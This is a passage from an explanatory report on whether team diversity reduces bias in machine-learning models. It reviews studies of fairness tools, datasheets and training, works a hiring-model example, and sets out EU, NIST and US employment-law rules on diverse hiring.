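| Whether to put all the inputs on a common scale | One bank marketing model that did so and seven that did not | Much smaller difference between age groups in the first model's selection rates |
| Whether to drop an input that seems redundant | Two income models, one of which left out years of education because another column recorded qualifications | The model without it was 3.6 times as inconsistent in its treatment of similar people |

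Biswas and Rajan present the first credit model as fairer at a small cost in accuracy, but it probably approved almost everyone. Its accuracy was 68.7% and its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted good risks that are correct) with the true positive rate, was 0.814. If 68.7% of applicants are good risks, a model that approves every applicant has a precision of 0.687 and a true positive rate of 1. Its F1 score is then:

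2 × 0.687 × 1 / (0.687 + 1) = 0.814

A lender could eliminate any gap in selection rates by approving everyone, but it would then have no reason to use a model. However, less biased models were not always less accurate. The most accurate of the eight credit models was less biased than five of the others.

Few people would guess that rescaling inputs or dropping a duplicate column affects fairness, and the software libraries' documentation didn't mention this. A developer who has experienced discrimination may be more motivated to test for it, but would still need the test to find which setting was responsible. Biswas and Rajan studied the code and not the people who wrote it, so their results can't show whether women or younger developers make different choices. The models they studied were also shared examples that companies may never have used.

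### The missing link between teams and products

The audits, incident databases and Kaggle study measured or described bias but did not record who was on the development teams. Research on teams does not measure bias in the teams' products, so none of this work links the make-up of a development team to measured bias in a product it released.

The closest thing to such a link is a comparison between countries. Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier research in which face recognition systems from Western countries did better on Western faces and those from Asian countries did better on Asian faces. They included Face++, a Chinese system, partly to see whether the same was true of gender classification, but their photos came only from African and Nordic parliaments, so they could not test whether it did better on Chinese faces. Developers in different countries also tend to have different training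 data and customers, so a national difference may not come from the developers' backgrounds.

A better study would start with many products that do the same task and test them all on the same people. NIST's face recognition tests already provide comparable results for many algorithms. Researchers would need confidential staff records showing who worked on each version, in what role and for how long. A company-wide diversity figure would be too crude, since the women might work in sales while men built the model. Researchers should choose the groups and fairness measures in advance, and check whether, for example, teams with more women build products with smaller gender gaps in their results.

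By the same standards as in the earlier calculations, the study would need about (2.8/*r*)² teams to detect a correlation of *r*. That is about 200 teams for a correlation of 0.2 and 780 for 0.1. If the link were as weak as the 0.058 that Wallrich and colleagues found between diversity and performance in research and development, the study would need about 2,300. By comparison, NIST's 2019 study covered 189 algorithms, some from the same developers.

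Several other factors could create a misleading link:

- Rich companies may be able to afford both wider recruitment and better training data.
- Managers who care about fairness may hire more diverse staff and also pay for more testing.
- A scandal may lead a company to fix its product and recruit more women at the same time.
- Newer products may be less biased because the technology has improved, while teams have also become more diverse.

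Researchers could reduce these problems by following the same companies over several years and checking whether bias changes after the make-up of their teams changes. They would need to choose carefully which differences between teams to adjust for. For example, if a diverse team reduces bias by insisting on better data, comparing only teams with equally good data would hide that effect.

Random assignment would give clearer answers, though assigning staff by sex or ethnicity could be unlawful. Some large employers rotate new recruits through several teams, and if they made these placements at random, some teams would be more mixed than others by chance. Researchers could then measure the bias in each team's first working model, count the faults the team reported and test the version it released. If mixed teams reported more faults but released equally biased products, the problem would lie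 in what happened after the faults were reported.

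## Tests of what organisations can do, and the legal limits

A company that wants less biased models can change who builds them or how those people work. Researchers have tried several such changes with practitioners, though some studies measured only what people said or noticed.

| Measure | What the closest test measured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Quiz answers and stated intentions | Staff time |
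| Fairness toolkits and warnings | Bias in finished models | Mental effort |
| Documentation of datasets | Whether engineers noticed problems | Writing and updating it |
| Better data | Bias in finished models | Collection, labelling and consent |
| Paid participation by affected groups | Accuracy of a trained model | Fees and possible distress |
| Named owners who can delay a launch | Nothing beyond interviews and case histories | Later releases |
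| Protected routes for raising concerns | Nothing beyond interviews | Investigating reports |
| Outside audits | Products before and after publication | Test data and access |

### Training

For *I'm Not Confident in Debiasing AI Systems Since I Know Too Little* (2023), Zhou, Cao and colleagues wrote two online tutorials about gender bias and tried them on 18 "AI creators": eight researchers, three developers, two product managers and five students. In the first tutorial, participants trained a hiring model on the records of a company that had rejected women who interviewed well. They then edited the records, trained the model again and compared the results. The second tutorial used sentence-completion software that had learned to link women with nursing and men with engineering.

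| Question | Correct before | Correct after the first tutorial | Correct after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which situations involve gender bias? | 5 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Which techniques reduce it? | 4 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 10 of 18 |

Participants answered the same questions each time, and no comparison group took the quiz without the tutorials, so practice may explain some of the improvement. About half still gave wrong answers at the end. One technique in the hiring tutorial was to leave gender out of the training data, although other details about an applicant can reveal it. Participants said they felt more confident and more willing to correct bias, but Zhou and colleagues did not test any models the participants built afterwards.

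Some participants doubted that their employers would let them use what they had learned. One product manager had already proposed a less stereotyped design for a "female" chatbot that taught children English. Her manager refused because the start-up wanted to release it quickly. Another participant ran recommendations for a video platform that assumed new users were male. He said that reducing bias could worsen the figures the company used to judge its success.

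Some of the engineers in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues received a reminder about bias, which takes less time than a tutorial. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, count simple reminders among the most effective ways to get engineers to make a hiring algorithm fairer, although in that experiment the reminders mainly made predictions less erratic.

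### Warnings and fairness toolkits

Software that points out problems while someone is building a model has had better results. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (2024), Harrison, Bryson and colleagues asked 51 data scientists to build a model that approves or rejects loans. The researchers invented the data to imitate a city with a history of discrimination, where lenders had approved 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants.

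A third of the participants saw warnings throughout the task, a third saw them only at the end, and a third saw none. The warnings identified columns that recorded race or gender, other columns that could stand in for them, and patterns in the missing data. They also showed how well the model worked for each group.

| | No warnings | Warnings at the end | Warnings throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender to make predictions | 12 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
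| Used ZIP code, which could stand in for race | 9 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Filled in missing values | 5 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Gap between racial groups in F1 score | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Early warnings seem to have worked better because people had not yet settled on a design. One participant who saw the warnings only at the end admitted that a model using race and sex could not be exactly fair, but submitted it with race included. Harrison and colleagues did not run significance tests because the groups were small. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, a difference as large as 5 out of 17 against 12 out of 17 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But this was one of many comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

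The smaller gap in F1 scores is harder to interpret because these scores measured how well a model reproduced the lenders' skewed decisions. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would score 1 for every group, leaving no gap, but would still approve 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants.

Of the participants, 84% were aged 18 to 34. Yet most of those who saw no warnings used race or gender, and nobody without early warnings worked out the main facts in those warnings. The study had too few older participants to show whether age made a difference, but being young clearly didn't make the warnings unnecessary.

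A shorter trial, *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows*, gave 34 people ten minutes to build a model from American mortgage data. Some saw a notice whenever they selected a sensitive attribute such as race, and charts explaining the model once it was finished. They used fewer sensitive attributes than people who saw only performance figures, and their models had smaller gaps in true positive rates. They did not find the tool significantly harder to use. Because they saw both the notices and the charts, it is unclear which helped.

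*Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) compared how a toolkit and a story affected the work of 12 data scientists, who built models to predict credit risk and income. The toolkit, Aequitas, compares a model's errors across groups. The story for the credit task described unfair lending, including unfair offers to women. Both led participants to check for bias more often and build fairer models than people who had no help, without losing accuracy. Aequitas improved fairness more than the story did, but it took more mental effort and motivated people less.

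Both approaches worked better for people who felt a personal connection to the problem, particularly those who could identify with the disadvantaged group. This result, from a task in which people built models, is a rare hint that a practitioner's background might matter. But 12 people are too few to establish this, and people can identify with a group they do not belong to. The story also named a group that lenders had treated unfairly, so it may have helped by showing participants where to look.

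Dong and colleagues cite interviews in which toolkits made practitioners more aware of unfairness but could also encourage them to treat fairness as a checklist and overlook wider harms. For example, a team that uses a toolkit to equalise true positive rates may never ask whether the label "qualified" is fair.

Some teams could reduce bias with techniques they already know. For a July 2025 preprint, *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues trained models 5,940 times to test ordinary practices such as filling in missing values, putting inputs on a common scale and balancing the data. No practice worked best in every case. Mutation testing, which checks whether small changes to the inputs alter a prediction, improved fairness in classification tasks, particularly with data on reoffending, finance and crime. Rescaling was the most effective practice for grouping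 similar records into clusters. A company therefore can't assume that prescribing the same practices to every team will deal with bias. Each team has to measure the effect on its own data.

### Documentation and better data

A datasheet records who collected a dataset, how they collected it, what it contains and which uses are suitable. It is meant to help engineers spot problems in data they did not collect. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this with 23 people who worked with machine learning, including engineers. She asked them to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned a face recognition system to catch thieves in jewellery shops. She had picked the 171 sample photos so that 71% showed men and 89% appeared to show white people. She gave 11 participants a datasheet that mentioned the imbalance and acknowledged that the people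 in the photos might not have agreed to this use.

| When participants first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| In the interview, before a question about ethics | 1 of 11 | 3 of 12 |
| When Boyd asked about ethical or legal issues | 2 of 11 | 5 of 12 |
| Never | 1 of 11 | 0 of 12 |

Boyd concluded that datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. Her results lean towards this conclusion, but a difference as large as 7 of 11 against 4 of 12 would arise by chance about 22% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they first raised a problem. The one person who never mentioned a problem had received a datasheet but had not read it.

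Everyone without a datasheet had named a problem by the end of the interview. Having a colleague ask "Did you notice any ethical or legal issues?" might therefore provide much of a datasheet's benefit for far less work, although a datasheet can reveal facts that nobody could guess from the data. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's killing, when racial bias was probably on more people's minds than usual.

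Participants who noticed the imbalance disagreed about how to correct it. Some wanted the photos to match the shops' customers, some wanted them to match the national population, and some wanted equal numbers from each group. Many proposed collecting more photos, but one planned to darken the skin of the white people in the existing ones, which would change the colour of the faces without adding any other variety. The sessions were too short for Boyd to compare the decisions of the two groups of participants.

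The evidence that better data reduces bias is stronger than the evidence that better documentation does. Better data made the engineers' programs less biased, and IBM and Microsoft credited it when their face analysis software improved. But a company has to pay to collect and label the data, and it has to ask people for consent.

### Participation, authority and audits

Companies don't always favour the measures with the best evidence. *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) reports a survey of AI start-ups, mostly in North America and Europe, from early 2021.

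| Action | Share of start-ups |
|---|---|
| Hired a programmer who was a woman or from a minority | 69% |
| Considered diversity when choosing training data | 46% |
| Sought expert advice | 35% |
| Offered training on unconscious bias | 27% |
| Turned down business because of their AI principles | 23% |
| Dropped training data because of their AI principles | 21% |
| Dismissed an employee because of their AI principles | 7% |

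Hiring was the most common action, but many start-ups would have hired such a programmer anyway. Bessen and colleagues did not measure bias in the start-ups' products, so the survey can't show whether any of these actions helped. Only 6% of the companies they contacted replied, and those that took ethics seriously may have been more likely to reply.

Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have written principles, after adjusting for size and location. These partners may insist on principles, but they may also prefer start-ups that already have them. If the first explanation is right, a large customer could do more to change a small company's behaviour than its own staff could.

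Paying members of affected groups to label data or test a product can bring in knowledge that the development team lacks. The panel can also include people outside those groups, since a mix of labels from members and non-members worked almost as well in the experiment by Suvarna and colleagues. A company that tries this should budget for psychological support as well as fees, because some testers find it distressing to provoke abuse of their own group.

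A named owner is one person who must approve a release and can refuse. Ethics staff without that power can only persuade. No published trial appears to have compared teams with and without such an owner. The owner's incentives matter as much as the title. British police chiefs had the authority to reduce bias in their face searches, but dropped the fix when it produced fewer leads. A company could avoid giving the role to someone whose bonus depends on the launch date.

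Protected reporting lets staff raise a concern with someone other than their manager, and that person must investigate it and protect them from retaliation. Ren and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that raising an ethical concern can become a personal liability, particularly for people from marginalised backgrounds. The EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but this may not cover reports about a biased model that complies with it. A company with many teams could test its own scheme by introducing it in some teams first, then comparing the numbers of faults reported and fixed in teams with and without it.

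Outside audits can change products, as the Gender Shades audit seems to have done. The auditors could test those products as ordinary customers, but they would need a company's permission to test its private hiring model. Ren and colleagues point out that fear of bad publicity gives companies a reason to withhold test results.

### How arguments about bias change managers' decisions

Someone who reports bias also has to decide how to present it. Cowgill and colleagues ran two online experiments, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants imagined they were executives deciding whether to adopt an algorithm. In one case, 71% of the job applicants the software recommended were men. In the other, lending software charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly higher interest. The existing human process was more unequal in both cases, but the researchers told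 only some participants this.

In the first experiment, some managers read an article arguing that AI can't escape society's biases. They recommended the algorithm less strongly than managers who read no article, by 0.28 standard deviations, and thought lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely. Their recommendations remained lower when they imagined that engineers would spend six months improving fairness. Other managers read an article arguing that a biased algorithm can still be fairer than people. They recommended the algorithm more strongly than those who read no article, by 0.19 standard deviations, though that difference could be due to chance.

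When managers had to choose between the algorithm and the existing process, the discouraging article had no statistically significant effect. There is clearer evidence that it reduced their enthusiasm than that it changed their decisions, so the claim in the paper's summary that such arguments lead managers to abandon AI is too strong.

Facts about the existing process mattered more than either article. According to the *Online Appendix for "The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism"*, managers who saw that the human process was more unequal scored 0.65 standard deviations higher. Some managers had to click to see this comparison, and those who had read the discouraging article appeared less interested in doing so.

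In the second experiment, managers read an outside expert's report for or against the algorithm. A favourable report raised their recommendations by 1.1 standard deviations compared with an unfavourable one. Some reports came from a sociologist, and others from a physicist who repeated the same points in mathematical notation. Cowgill and colleagues write that the mathematical version strengthened the effect of unfavourable reports by 0.21 standard deviations and of favourable ones by 0.27.

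However, their tables show that 0.27 is the difference between the two effects. The effect on favourable reports was only 0.06 (0.27 − 0.21), which could easily be chance. The mathematics made only the case against the algorithm more persuasive, and only when managers had to answer yes or no.

These decisions were hypothetical and the people making them had nothing at stake, but they suggest that a practitioner who finds bias should tell managers the size of the gap, how unequal the current process is, and what a correction would cost. Otherwise the company may return to human decisions that are more biased and harder to audit.

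### A hiring team decides who can stop a release

Suppose a company is building a model to rank job applicants. The team agrees at the start who will check each stage and who can stop the work.

| Stage | What to check | Who checks | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Whether "stayed two years" penalises people whom the company treated badly | An HR analyst, with paid advice from former employees | Fairness lead |
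| Collecting data | Who is missing, and whether some managers gave harsher ratings | A data scientist who did not assemble the data | Fairness lead |
| Building the model | Inputs that could stand in for gender, age or ethnicity | The model's builder, with automatic warnings | Lead data scientist |
| Testing | Selection, true positive and false positive rates by group and combination of groups | A tester from another team | Fairness lead |
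| Release | Unresolved faults and instructions for recruiters | Product manager and a lawyer | Fairness lead |
| Use | Monthly results and complaints | HR staff | Head of recruitment |

The fairness lead works outside the product division and has no bonus tied to the launch. Only the chief executive can overrule the lead, and must give reasons in writing. Anyone on the team can take a concern directly to the company's legal department.

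Before seeing any results, the team decides that the true positive rates of any two groups should differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The tester then finds that the model selects 80% of 500 qualified applicants from group A and 60% of 500 from group B. The gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The fairness lead stops the release because the gap exceeds the limit and is far too large to be due to chance.

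The data scientists discover that the model marks people down for career breaks, and they train it again without that information. In a new test with equally large groups, it selects 78% of qualified applicants from group A and 74% from group B. The gap is now 4 points, which seems to meet the limit. But the margin of error is still about 5.3 points, so the real gap could be as large as 9. To measure it to within 2 points, the tester would need about

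1.96² × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.02² ≈ 3,500

qualified applicants from each group. The company has nothing like that number. The fairness lead therefore allows a three-month trial in one department, where recruiters must read every application whatever its score. The product manager loses three months, and the recruiters save no time until the trial ends.

A more diverse team might have raised the issue of career breaks sooner. The procedure gives people several chances to catch the problem even if nobody on the team has taken a career break, and it gives someone the authority to act on what they find. It would still fail if the ratings used to define "qualified" were unfair, so the data-stage check includes the managers' ratings.

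### What the EU and NIST texts say about diverse teams

Two influential official texts recommend diverse teams, but neither requires them. One is the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Article 95 asks the EU's AI Office and member states to help organisations write voluntary codes of conduct. These might cover inclusive and diverse design, including through "the establishment of inclusive and diverse development teams" and the participation of people with a stake in the system. Under the Act's timetable, the article applies from August 2026. A company that ignores this suggestion does not break the law, though it may have binding duties under other articles, such as those on data for high-risk systems.

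The AI Risk Management Framework, which the American standards agency NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary. Under its provision Govern 3.1, decisions about AI risks throughout a system's life should be "informed by a diverse team". Its examples of diversity include demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and background, so it covers both demographic and cognitive diversity. A company could diversify the team that informs these decisions by consulting advisers as well as by recruiting developers.

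In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies that cite Govern 3.1 in a policy or contract should therefore specify the 2023 version. Neither text cites a trial showing that diverse teams build fairer models, and neither overrides employment law.

### What employers can and can't do

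In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers from hiring or rejecting people because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It protects white people and men as well as minorities and women. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (June 2025) that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than others.

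A manager therefore can't choose a woman over a man because she might notice bias against women. The law allows sex to be a job requirement in rare cases, but never race. In March 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, said that a general business interest in diversity does not justify decisions based on race, even if the employer expects practical benefits. Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 allow some narrow, temporary plans to correct severe imbalances, but a company that relied on them now would take a considerable legal risk.

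American federal law treats age differently. It protects workers aged 40 and over, and does not stop an employer from preferring an older person to a younger one. A company that recruited only people under 30 in the belief that they would build fairer models would probably be breaking the law. A scheme for people new to data science is legally safer if a 45-year-old career changer can apply on equal terms.

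Disability is different because federal law does not let people without disabilities sue an employer for favouring a disabled person. Under American rules, the company behind the sign language translator could have preferred a deaf applicant, and it could certainly have required fluency in sign language.

European law gives employers more freedom to favour under-represented groups. EU court decisions since the 1990s let an employer favour a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, if the preference is not automatic and the employer considers each candidate individually. Britain's Equality Act has a similar tie-break rule for characteristics that include race and sex. Neither lets an employer hire a less qualified person simply to balance a team.

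Employers in all these places can usually advertise more widely, remove needless requirements, ask every applicant the same interview questions and pay fairly. They can also select for knowledge gained from, for example, testing software with disabled users. American employers need to make sure that such criteria are not a disguised test of race. In July 2025, the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money against using "lived experience" in this way. A safer criterion, drawn from standpoint theory, is what applicants have learned by working on a problem, because people of any background can show evidence of that.

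American law also affects two measures described earlier. Employers may not use different pass marks for different races or sexes in employment tests, so the hiring team probably could not close a gap by lowering the pass mark for one group. A separate law bans racial discrimination in contracts, including those with freelancers, so a company that pays annotators by the task and accepts people from only one ethnic group should take legal advice first, even if it is trying to measure bias.

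### The dispute over diversity programmes

The American government has opposed diversity programmes since January 2025. Within two days of taking office, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their programmes. He also revoked a 1965 order that required government contractors to take affirmative action, and made contractors and grant recipients certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes. These orders did not change Title VII, and opponents have challenged them in court, but they made some companies more cautious about practices that may be legal. Meta closed its main diversity programmes that January, and Google dropped its targets for hiring from under-represented groups a month later.

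Critics of these programmes argue on moral grounds that employers should judge applicants as individuals. A man who loses a job because a team wants more women may have done nothing to cause the imbalance, and the woman who gets it may find that colleagues doubt her ability. Critics also make the practical argument that companies have promised better results than they can demonstrate. On AI bias, the evidence supports this practical argument, since the experiment with engineers did not find that women wrote less biased programs than men.

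That argument applies only to programmes whose purpose is better models. Many supporters value diverse hiring as a matter of justice. Jobs in AI bring high pay and influence over systems that affect millions of people, and women hold only about a quarter to a third of these jobs. If unfair barriers keep people out, removing them is right even if every model stays as biased as before. Men do not have to prove that their presence makes software fairer before they can apply. Supporters add that people who live with a system's decisions should have some say in its design, even if they are no better at spotting errors.

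Critics can accept much of this and still object to preferences. An unequal workforce does not by itself show that an employer discriminated, because differences in training and in who applies also contribute. Supporters reply that schools, families and earlier employers shape those differences, so a company that only treats applicants equally will reproduce them. Measuring the bias in a model won't settle their disagreement about how much an employer should do to correct unfairness that began elsewhere.

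Employers who hire for reasons of justice also demand less of the people they hire. A Black data scientist recruited in the hope of reducing racial bias may be given extra fairness work and blamed if the company releases a biased model. Someone hired on fair terms to do the same job as everyone else has no duty to provide special insight into discrimination.
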